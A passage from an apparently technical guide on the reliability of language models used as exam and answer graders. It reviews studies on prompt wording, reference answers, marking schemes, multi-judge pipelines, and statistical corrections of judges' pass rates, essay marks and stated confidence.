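On the vision exam, the strict version pushed 14 of the 17 open models to an average error of at least 8 marks, about three times the difference between the human graders. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave nearly everyone zero. The commercial models also became less accurate but did not default to zero. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 marks to 4.43, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

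On three models that the researchers examined more closely, the ban on partial credit was enough to make two stop grading, and the minimum-score rule did more damage to the third. The sentence calling the model harsh had little effect, changing the average error by less than two marks.

The ban contradicts a rubric that awards partial marks, which may be why some models' comments didn't match their scores. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions given a zero had comments listing partial credit. But removing the itemised marks from the prompt made the collapse worse, so this conflict can't be the whole explanation.

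On the machine-learning exam, the same strict prompt made ten open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Under the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had over-marked this exam, and those that over-marked most tended to benefit most from the strict prompt. The largest model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had over-marked by 9.5 marks. The strict prompt cancelled part of this error by lowering its marks, which isn't evidence that the model got better at recognising bad code.

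Lenient wording also helped on one exam and hurt on the other. On the vision exam, where GPT-5.4 had been too harsh, it cut the model's average error from 4.69 marks to 2.69, but on the machine-learning exam it raised the error from 4.30 to 8.30.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, also found that their model judges needed looser instructions. They had six commercial model configurations mark a discrete-mathematics exam with seven questions and about 28 students. Their baseline prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, which in early runs led the models to withhold credit for partly correct reasoning. They then wrote a "liberal" prompt that told the models to give credit for valid ideas even when the notation or wording was imperfect.

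The liberal prompt made all six configurations more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 marks to 8.00, and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's from 15.96 to 11.25.

The baseline errors seem to come from a threshold set too high. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was off by 2.29 marks per question, or about 16 marks over seven questions, which is almost exactly its error on the total. If it had been too harsh on some questions and too generous on others, the errors would have partly cancelled in the total.

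The liberal prompt didn't consistently improve how the models ranked the students. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, though with 28 students a drop of that size could be due to chance. Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal prompt after seeing the models mark this exam, so it may help less on another one.

Having a model reason before it gives a verdict is inexpensive, and it made the marks more accurate rather than only shifting them up or down. On the vision exam, turning on reasoning for Gemini Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, closed about three quarters of the gap between its error (3.34) and Gemini 3 Flash's (1.64).

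### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Users who already have many human-graded answers can train the judge instead of searching for the right wording. The two-exam study did this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers trained five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams and tested them on answers from other students.

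The average error fell from 5.54 marks to 1.87 on the vision exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine-learning exam. The human graders differed by 2.83 and 5.19 marks on these students. The harsh prompts that had added as much as 20 marks to the original models' error now added at most 0.32.

Fine-tuning seems to have improved the model's ability to distinguish between students, as well as its threshold. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave the vision students very similar marks, with a standard deviation of 2.1 compared with 8.0 for the human marks. Afterwards, its marks varied almost as much as the human marks and differed from them by only 2.0 on average.

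Training on one exam also reduced errors on the other, though by much less than training on both. Both exams came from the same university, so the study doesn't show how well a fine-tuned judge would do elsewhere.

### Reference answers

A reference answer takes more work than a new sentence in the prompt because somebody has to write and check it. Without one, judges tend to give high marks to almost everything. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this happens because most responses look strong when the judge sees them alone.

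Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first measured each judge's knowledge of the task it was marking. They then had the judges grade answers with and without a reference answer, and varied where the reference appeared in the prompt. Across three languages, the judges tended to over-credit wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings.

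The 85% is the highest figure, not a typical one, and reversing a verdict doesn't necessarily improve it. But Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the changes with human judgments and found that the two generally agreed. They recommend testing a judge with reference answers on a sample before using it without them.

Figures in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) suggest that a judge is better at telling sound answers from flawed ones when it has relevant knowledge or a reference answer. On 500 test pairs, a judge with no supporting evidence had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound and flawed answers) of 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy rose to 85.2% with relevant knowledge and to 91.9% with the reference answer instead. With the reference, the judge wrongly flagged 4.4% of the sound answers, which implies that it accepted about 12% of the flawed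 ones. A shift in threshold alone could hardly produce such a large gain. Part of the gain is easy to get, though, because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice the match.

In other cases the reference mainly lowers the marks. In the two-exam study, removing the reference solution from Gemini Flash-Lite's prompt on the vision exam moved its marks from 1.8 too low on average to 3.3 too high. The marks shifted by about five out of 35, but the model's average error grew by only about 0.8.

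A reference answer can also make up for a weaker judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 decision models, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. With a reference answer, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, a set of questions with checkable answers, and there was no statistically significant difference between them and Claude Opus.

Reference answers stop helping when a question has many good answers. On tasks that test whether a response follows precise instructions, one decision model was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. A reference shows one way to follow the instructions, but the judge may treat its wording or structure as required. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found signs of the same problem with summaries, where a reference seemed to make the judge flag more error-free sentences. That result was statistically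 significant under only one of the paper's two scoring methods.

A wrong reference answer can cause over-crediting directly. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values an agent enters when it uses a software tool. It replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and changed nothing else. On two of the benchmarks, four judges accepted wrong values 20 to 58 percentage points more often and correct values 15 to 57 points less often.

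*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a different problem in question answering, where judges failed to apply a reference reliably if it contradicted what they had learned in training. The two results are compatible, because training doesn't teach a model which value an agent should enter in one particular task, so the model has little basis for rejecting a wrong reference. For a well-known fact, though, training may have given it a strong prior.

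This matters most when the judge would get the question wrong itself. If the judge has learned that gravity stops at 400 kilometres, a correct reference answer may not fully override the error. An examiner can test for this by giving the judge the reference and a few answers that contain the misconception.

### RefGrader's marking schemes for proofs

A reference solution doesn't specify how many marks a partial solution deserves. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having a model turn reference solutions into a marking scheme for each problem. They tested it on 90 proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist problems and on a larger collection of competition proofs from the website MathArena. Gemini 2.5 Pro did all the grading and had also written the 90 shortlist proofs.

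In the single-turn version, the model read the problem and the proof, looked for errors step by step, and gave a mark from 0 to 7. It tended to over-mark proofs that deserved 4 or less and almost never gave a mark below 3.

The full workflow has five steps:

1. The model groups the available reference solutions by approach.
2. It finds the group that most resembles the proof it has to mark.
3. It breaks the reference solution into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
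4. It divides the seven marks among the main ideas and sets rules for partial credit.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, both directly and by checking for contradictions with the reference, and then applies the marking scheme.

The second and fifth steps have to run for every proof. The others can run once per problem, which saves computation when many students answer the same question.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested a version that gave the model a matching reference solution but no marking scheme, so the two effects can be separated. Rank correlation measures how closely the order in which the model's marks rank the proofs matches the order from the human marks.

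| Method | Average error, MathArena | Rank correlation, MathArena | Average error, shortlist | Rank correlation, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn grading | 2.32 | 0.63 | 1.76 | 0.60 |
| Reference solution only | 2.27 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| Reference and marking scheme | 1.49 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Same, with more marks for harder ideas | 1.33 | 0.77 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

The reference solution accounts for most of the improvement in ranking, and the marking scheme for most of the reduction in error. On MathArena, the reference alone raised the rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.72 but barely made the marks more accurate. Adding the scheme then cut the average error by about a third. This suggests that the reference helps the model tell better proofs from worse ones, and the scheme helps it give each proof the right number of marks.

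Single-turn grading was less accurate than giving every proof the average human mark, which would have produced an error of about 1.87 on MathArena and 1.68 on the shortlist. Adding the reference alone didn't beat this baseline on MathArena, but the full workflow easily did.

The workflow mostly improves the grading of partial credit. The single-turn grader already separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, so the other steps may add little for someone who only needs a pass or fail. Averaging several single-turn runs brought no consistent improvement, which suggests the workflow's advantage doesn't come just from more computation.

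For the astronaut question, a marking scheme might give one mark for the orbit, two for saying that gravity still acts at that height and two for explaining that the crew and the station fall together. A judge that follows this scheme can't give four marks to an answer that says gravity has stopped. Gonzalez and colleagues' rubric comparison suggests that judges don't always follow a scheme closely.

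### Separate judges for separate flaws

One prompt that asks about every kind of error can be harder to apply than several that each ask about one. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, first had a single judge assess whole solutions to olympiad-level inequality problems. On 80 solutions that humans had labelled, it agreed poorly with the labels. They replaced it with five judges, and a solution has to pass all of them:

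- One checks the final answer, and recognises that 1/√2 and √2/2 are the same number.
- One looks for general claims that rest only on a few worked examples.
- One looks for missing steps and unsupported assertions.
- One looks for rounded numbers in places where the argument needs exact ones.
- One extracts the arithmetic, converts it to computer code and runs it.

The final-answer judge matched the human labels every time. The judges for missing steps and for rounding were each right 96% of the time, and the judge for worked examples 91%.

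The arithmetic judge was right only 71% of the time. The published figures are consistent with it passing 47 of the 48 solutions with sound arithmetic and 22 of the 32 with a calculation error. This assumes that a "positive" in the study means a solution free of the error, which fits the judge's high pass rates on the test set. So a specialised judge can be very lenient too, even when it runs code. The arithmetic judge may not be extracting the calculations that contain the mistakes.

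Requiring a solution to pass all five checks also makes the combined judge stricter. On the same assumption, each of the four judges of reasoning steps passes 97% or 98% of the solutions that don't have the type of flaw it checks for. If their mistakes are independent, about 9% of completely sound solutions would fail at least one check. Adding judges would raise that figure.

The study compares the single judge with human verdicts on whole solutions, and each specialised judge with human verdicts on one kind of flaw, which is an easier question. It therefore doesn't directly show how much better the combined verdict is than the single judge's. The high accuracy on missing steps is still good evidence that a narrow prompt can help a judge find a flaw that a general judge overlooks.

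The extra checks can change results a lot. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the test problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. Marking only the final answers would have given full credit to many solutions that the other judges considered unsound.

### Repeated checks in several stages

Sometimes nobody can supply a reference answer. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and needed judges to screen models' answers. They tested judging methods on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, and hid those answers from the judges. Five models answered 500 of the exam's questions, and about 13% of their answers were right.

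With a simple prompt asking whether the answer was correct, the judges accepted far too many answers. OpenAI's o3-mini accepted about 88%, which was 75 percentage points too high. The more capable o3 accepted about 49%, which was 36 points too high. Judges also tended to overrate answers from their own developer's models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated answers from all the models.

Nie and colleagues then built a pipeline with three stages. In the first, the judge works out which question the answer seems to address and compares it with the real one. In the second, it looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors. In the third, it decides whether the answer is accurate and complete. Each stage runs three times, and an answer passes a stage only if all three runs accept it. The astronaut answer would probably pass the first stage, since it clearly addresses the right question, so the second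 stage would have to catch the mistake about gravity.

The next table shows how this affected different judges. The study reports the rates for sound answers and the share of accepted answers that were sound. The other columns are calculated from its published accuracy figures.

| Judge and method | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Accepted answers that were sound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
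| o3-mini, simple prompt | 96.9% | 86.9% | 14.3% | 0.75 | −1.50 |
| o3-mini, pipeline | 93.9% | 74.5% | 15.8% | 0.88 | −1.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 90.8% | 88.7% | 13.3% | 0.11 | −1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pipeline | 16.0% | 14.2% | 20.0% | 0.08 | +1.03 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78.5% | 44.9% | 20.7% | 0.92 | −0.33 |
| o3, pipeline | 34.4% | 11.3% | 31.0% | 0.81 | +0.81 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both pipelines must accept | 24.6% | 5.5% | 40.0% | 0.91 | +1.14 |

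Nie and colleagues report that the o3 pipeline largely removed the over-optimism, which they measure as the judge's pass rate minus the true share of correct answers. The pipeline did pass close to the right number of answers, 71 when 64 were correct, but only because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. It wrongly accepted 49 answers and wrongly rejected 42, so only 22 of the 71 it passed were correct.

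It therefore rejected about two thirds of the sound answers, up from about a fifth with the simple prompt. Its d′ didn't improve. If o3 had kept the same d′ as with the simple prompt and used a threshold strict enough to accept 11.3% of the flawed answers, we would expect it to accept about 38% of the sound ones, slightly more than the pipeline did. Each d′ for o3 is uncertain by roughly 0.35 in either direction because there were only about 65 sound answers, so a modest gain or loss is possible.

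The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how misleading accuracy can be. Its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 73.2% with the pipeline, which Nie and colleagues give as evidence that the pipeline helps. But both before and after, it accepted flawed answers at almost the same rate as sound ones. Its accuracy rose because it went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything, on a test where most answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time, more often than any method in the study.

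More repetition didn't help either. When each stage ran five times instead of three, o3 accepted fewer sound answers (25.4%), and the share of accepted answers that were sound fell to 26.2%. Repeated runs of one model probably miss the same flaws, and they can also reject answers for random reasons.

The pipeline can still be worth using when an expert will read whatever passes. It saved experts a lot of reading on the unanswered Stack Exchange questions, where even the best model produced passing answers to only 15%. But its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. Of the 144 answers that passed in total, experts managed to check 91 and found 10 correct. Many of the wrong ones cited nonexistent references, which the pipeline hadn't caught.

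### Which change to try

Each of these changes suits a different fault in the judge.

| What the judge does | Change to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the work well but passes too much of it | An instruction that says what a pass requires, without banning partial credit | How much sound work it now rejects |
| Withholds marks for valid but untidy work | An instruction to give credit for valid ideas | Whether weak work now gets too many marks |
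| Misses flaws in questions with one right answer | A reference answer checked by an expert | Correct answers that take another route |
| Misses flaws in questions with many good answers | A checklist of what any good answer must contain | Good answers that the checklist didn't foresee |
| Finds flaws but gives too much partial credit | A marking scheme that sets the marks for each step | Errors on weak and strong work separately |
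| Keeps missing one kind of flaw | A separate judge for that flaw | That judge's own false-accept rate |
| Lets through flawed work that would be very costly | Repeated checks that must all agree, with a capable judge | Whether it still accepts enough sound work to be useful |

Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to see which change helped. The final test should be run on answers that were not used to choose that change.

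## Correcting scores with a human-graded sample

An evaluator can measure a judge's errors and adjust its scores instead of trying to make the judge stricter. Experts first grade an anchor set, a fixed set of answers like those the judge will mark. The judge grades the same answers, and the evaluator uses the differences to correct the judge's scores on answers that no human has graded.

The right correction depends on how the scores will be used. A developer comparing two models needs an accurate average, such as the share of answers that deserve to pass. A student needs an accurate mark for one essay. Someone deciding which verdicts to rely on needs the judge's stated confidence to match how often it is right. The average is the easiest to correct, but correcting it does not make the student's mark more accurate.

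### Correcting a pass rate

The correction starts from the formula given earlier for a judge's pass rate, here called the observed rate. The true rate is the share of answers that are actually sound, and the true-negative rate is the share of flawed answers that the judge rejects:

observed rate = (true-accept rate + true-negative rate − 1) × true rate + (1 − true-negative rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) then solves this for the true rate:

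true rate = (observed rate + true-negative rate − 1) / (true-accept rate + true-negative rate − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the lenient judge from the earlier example, with a true-accept rate of 96% and a true-negative rate of 25%, marks a new batch of 1,000 answers and passes 93.9% of them:

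true rate = (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.189 / 0.21 = 0.90

So about 90% of the new answers are sound. The denominator, Youden's J, is 0.21, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the observed rate nearly fivefold. If the judge had passed 94.9% of this batch, one percentage point more than it did, the corrected rate would have been 94.8%.

Errors in the anchor set also affect the corrected rate. If the evaluator overestimates the true-accept rate by one point, the corrected rate falls by about four points. Overestimating the true-negative rate by one point changes it by only about half a point, because few of the answers are flawed. An anchor set used for this correction therefore needs plenty of sound answers, while one used to measure the false-accept rate needs flawed ones.

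Lee and colleagues combine these sources of error in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate on n new answers and θ is the corrected rate. The true-negative rate q₀ comes from m₀ flawed anchors, and the true-accept rate q₁ from m₁ sound ones. With 900 sound and 100 flawed anchors, the 95% interval for the lenient judge's corrected rate runs from about 80% to almost 100%. For the discerning judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of sound answers and 20% of flawed ones, the interval would run from about 86% to 94%.

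The formula can also be used to decide how many sound and flawed answers to grade. For the lenient judge, the interval is narrowest when the graded sample has about four sound answers for every flawed one. This calculation needs rough error rates, so Lee and colleagues recommend first grading a small pilot set, with about ten answers of each kind, to estimate them.

Correcting the pass rate doesn't identify which answers are flawed. About 75 of the 939 answers that passed are flawed. If an examiner failed 39 of the 939 at random to bring the pass rate down to 90%, about 36 of those 39 would be sound.

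A good judge's results may also need correcting when the thing it looks for is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly called 3.2% of the others similar. At those rates, if it called 5% of a new set similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. The study applied its correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers. The labelled sample contained no pairs of that kind, and the paper says it didn't test whether the error rates hold for them.

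### When human grades alone are better

If the human-graded answers are a random sample of the work being assessed, the human grades alone can be used to estimate how much of that work is sound. If experts find 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers sound, they can report 90%, give or take 2 points. Using the same grades to correct the lenient judge's score widens the margin to about 10 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human grading alone, given the same number of human grades and unlimited marking by the judge. For the correction to be more precise, a judge that is equally accurate on sound and flawed answers must be right at least 85% of the time, and at 85% it helps only when about half the answers are sound. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition for greater precision on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from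 two anonymous models, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Correction is more useful when the anchor set is reused. The average human grade applies only to the batch it came from, but the judge's two rates can hold for a later batch with more flawed work if the kinds of flaws are similar.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' average on the anchor set and adds the difference between the judge's pass rate on the new answers and its pass rate on the anchors. A refined version, PPI++, scales that difference by how informative the judge is. If the judge can't tell sound answers from flawed ones, PPI++ uses the experts' average alone, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes very unstable.

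Prediction-powered inference assumes that the anchors and the new answers have the same share of sound work. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested a method with a similar weakness, which learns how judge scores translate into human grades. About 51% of the test answers were sound. The method's estimate was 14 points too low when 30% of the anchors were sound and 14 points too high when 70% were. The Rogan-Gladen correction was off by less than 0.7 points on average. The learned translation needed fewer human grades, so it may be the better choice when the evaluator can make the anchors match the new work.

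### When a judge's error rates depend on the author

The pass-rate correction fails when the judge's error rates change, and they can change just because a different model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. Gemma was better by 4.8 points.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
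|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rates, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared anchor set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with a separate anchor set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with a separate anchor set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, it only divides the difference between their scores by J, so it makes the gap look larger but can't reverse a wrong ranking. Here −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33, which suggests the shared rates came from Qwen's answers.

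The paper recommends estimating J for each model, with an interval, before sharing an anchor set. That check can miss problems when two models are close. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

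Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate the quality of a new model when humans had graded only older ones. Fourteen language models wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs from 69 assignments, and the same 14 then judged every comment as valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it suggested something wrong or mentioned code that wasn't in the program. Experts labelled all the comments from six of the models. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3.

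Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%).

The largest error by a single judge was 17.6 percentage points, made by a judge that was too strict. It rated 75.2% of the comments from Qwen Coder Plus as valid, while the experts rated 92.8% as valid. Lenient judges made smaller errors on this measure because few comments were invalid.

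Majority voting, which called a comment valid if at least 8 of the 14 judges did, reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points. Part of the remaining error came from outputs with no usable verdict, since each one meant one fewer vote for calling the comment valid. After the researchers repaired most of these outputs, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. But majority voting still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most of the judges were lenient.

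The researchers then tried a minority veto, which marks a comment invalid if at least four judges reject it. The largest error fell to 2.8 points, and repairing the outputs made little difference. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones.

That means it still accepted 69% of the invalid comments. Its estimates were close because wrong acceptances (about 5% of all comments) nearly cancelled out wrong rejections (about 4%). If every judge rejected 25% of invalid comments and 4% of valid ones, and their mistakes were independent, requiring four votes to reject a comment would catch about 48% of the invalid comments and reject almost no valid ones. The real veto did worse because the judges shared many mistakes. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch them.

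Choosing four as the number of votes also required human labels, so the veto is itself a form of calibration.

For more precise estimates, Jain and colleagues used a regression built on the same equation as the pass-rate correction. Each of the 14 judges has a pass rate for each of the 14 authors, which gives 196 observed rates. To fit these rates, the regression estimates each author's share of valid comments and two error rates for each judge, 42 values in all. A penalty keeps the estimates close to the values established by the human labels, with the heaviest weight on the judges' true-negative rates.

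Human labels are essential because a high pass rate could reflect either a good author or a lenient judge. Without any labelled datasets, each containing all the comments from one author, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With one, the regression matched the best voting rule, and with five, its largest error fell to 1.2 points.

When five of the six labelled datasets are used for calibration, only one is left for testing, so the "maximum" error is the only error. The published 1.2 points is the average of that error over the six possible choices, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors. Jain and colleagues do report, however, that with four or more labelled datasets, even the worst choice of datasets beat the best voting rule.

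The six authors were also similar in quality, which made the task easier. Predicting that the remaining author would match the average of the other five would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halved that error, but it took about 5,000 labelled comments. It also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every author, and the biology comparison shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

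### Correcting essay marks

For marks on a scale, the simplest correction is to subtract the judge's average error on the anchor set from every later mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how well this works for essays. The hypotheses and analysis were pre-registered (fixed before data collection), but the calibration tests came later and are exploratory.

Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. Marks run from 0 to 1,000. Each essay had one human mark, which came from a website where students submit essays for correction.

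The judges' marks correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their averages differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the 12 judges to mark too high overall, was 30 points too high on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 too low. On a set of English essays, the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

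Even these mostly harsh judges over-credited weak work. On average, they marked the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Noise in the human marks exaggerates both figures. The English essays had a second marker, which made it possible to remove this effect. The judges still narrowed the gap between weak and strong essays in two of the four sets, but the narrowing disappeared in one set and reversed in the other.

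Subtracting each judge's average error reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Going from 30 anchors to 100 therefore added little. A straight-line correction, which can also stretch or shrink the scale, reduced the typical error to 154.

The error remaining after correction is large. The study's figures imply that the human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average mark would have produced a typical error of about 180. The judges did worse than that before correction and only modestly better after it. With correlations of about 0.52, no straight-line correction could bring the typical error much below 154.

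Minimising the typical error can also make marks for weak essays less accurate. The straight-line correction with the smallest typical error pulls uncertain marks towards the average. At a correlation of 0.52, it would over-mark an essay that deserved 200 points less than average by about 146 points. Stretching the judge's marks to the same spread as the human marks would reduce that to about 96, but the typical error over all essays would rise to about 176. Sunkavalli tried a correction like this, which matches the whole distribution of marks, and got a typical error of 178. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but restoring the spread should produce an error of about that size.

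Correcting a harsh judge can make it over-credit, passing essays that should fail. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The 56% it had wrongly failed deserved to pass, so at most 44% of the essays deserved to fail, and the corrected judge passed at least 36% of those. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

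The correction may not work for another marking scheme either. On the same essays, asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones changed some judges' harshness by up to 0.8 standard deviations.

### Upgrades and long marking sessions

An anchor set only provides information about the judge model that marked it, and providers keep replacing their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays.

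| Change of judge | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the shift isn't consistent even within the Claude Sonnet line, so the effect of one upgrade doesn't predict the effect of the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 mid-year, its students' marks would fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. Recalibrating the new version on 100 anchor essays removed the shift on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

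A smaller sample is enough to detect that a new version marks differently. When both versions marked the same 20 essays, comparing their marks revealed each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably took about 100 essays. Users should save the old version's marks on these essays because they may lose access to that version, as the study did with Sonnet 4 partway through.

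Marks still need recalibration when they are averaged over repeated runs. Averaging made them more stable but left them just as far from the human standard, because every run shared the same bias.

A judge's standard can also change within a session if each new answer is added to a conversation that already contains earlier ones. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reading reports from a graduate software-engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports in separate conversations, and then in one continuing conversation, with the reports in alphabetical order of file name in one version and in reverse order in another. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

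Grades in the continuing conversations differed significantly from those in separate ones, and the rankings changed too. Consistency between the alphabetical session and the separate conversations was only 0.374, where 1 is perfect. Consistency between repeated runs in separate conversations had been at least 0.67 on the full set of 180 reports, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

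The researchers say that the model's grades drifted away from the human ones, but the evidence is thin. They counted how many of the reports with low human grades also ranked in the model's bottom fifth. The published percentages fit 5 out of 12 for separate conversations and 3 or 4 out of 12 for the long sessions, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also found no simple trend as the sessions went on. In the Cardiff essay study, both versions of ChatGPT were most generous when they marked all the essays in one chat, so long sessions may make grading more lenient, but the Grok study doesn't establish whether its grades became more lenient or harsher.

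The safest approach is to mark every answer, including the anchors, in a new conversation. If the judge marks each anchor separately but marks the students' work in one long session, the correction is based on a different marking procedure from the one used for the students.

### Correcting stated confidence

Some judges give a confidence level with each verdict. These levels are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right. Calibrated confidence would help decide which verdicts a human should check, but a judge can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about some kinds of answer.

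Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and states 80% confidence each time. It is right 95% of the time when the better answer is the longer one and 65% when it is the shorter one. With equal numbers of each, the judge is right 80% of the time overall, so its confidence looks correct. Raising or lowering every confidence figure by the same amount can't fix both groups.

Multicalibration requires the judge's stated confidence to match how often it is right within each of many groups, which may overlap. A program must be able to identify each group without the right verdict. For example, a group can contain the comparisons where the first answer is longer, but not those where the longer answer is better, because identifying them requires the verdict. A typical procedure looks for a group and a range of confidence where the judge's confidence is consistently too high or too low, adjusts it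 there, and repeats until it finds no large error.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies this to language models with a method called CaLLM. The judge first gives its confidence that a person would prefer the first of two answers. A language model, which was the judge itself in the main tests, also converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and CaLLM subtracts one list from the other. An existing program, MCGrad, then uses this difference, the judge's confidence and a set of human preferences to learn where the confidence needs adjusting. The evaluator doesn't have to name the biases in advance.

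The tests used Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge and five datasets, each with between 709 and about 74,000 human comparisons. CaLLM reduced the typical calibration error linked to answer order by about 64%, to answer length by 60%, and to whether the judge's own model family had written the answers by 46%. The other methods reduced these errors by at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Telling CaLLM which answer was longer, which came first and which came from the judge's family reduced the errors further.

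CaLLM can also change individual verdicts. If the judge prefers the first answer with 55% confidence and the correction lowers that to 45%, the verdict switches to the second answer. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, with the clearest gains on larger datasets. On the smallest, CaLLM was no more accurate than the best existing method.

These results don't yet show that CaLLM reduces over-crediting, because every test involved picking the better of two answers, and such comparisons can hide leniency. The paper leaves the scoring of single answers to later work.

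In exam marking, the groups might be questions or common misconceptions. For example, a judge might usually be right when it is 90% sure, but often wrong at that confidence on answers about weightlessness. A correction for that group could help, but the anchor set would need enough of those answers, and the paper's guarantees weaken for rare groups. The guarantees also weaken when the numbers that represent an answer don't reflect what the judge gets wrong, which is a particular risk when an otherwise sound answer contains a subtle error.

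## Second markers and human review

Calibration can correct the average mark, but a flawed answer that got too many marks stays over-credited until someone rereads it. Examiners address unreliable marking through moderation, in which a second marker reviews the first marker's grades before they become final. When a model marks first, the second marker can be another model or a person. Another model costs little to run but tends to repeat the first model's mistakes, while a person usually has time to review only some of the answers.

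### How examiners moderate

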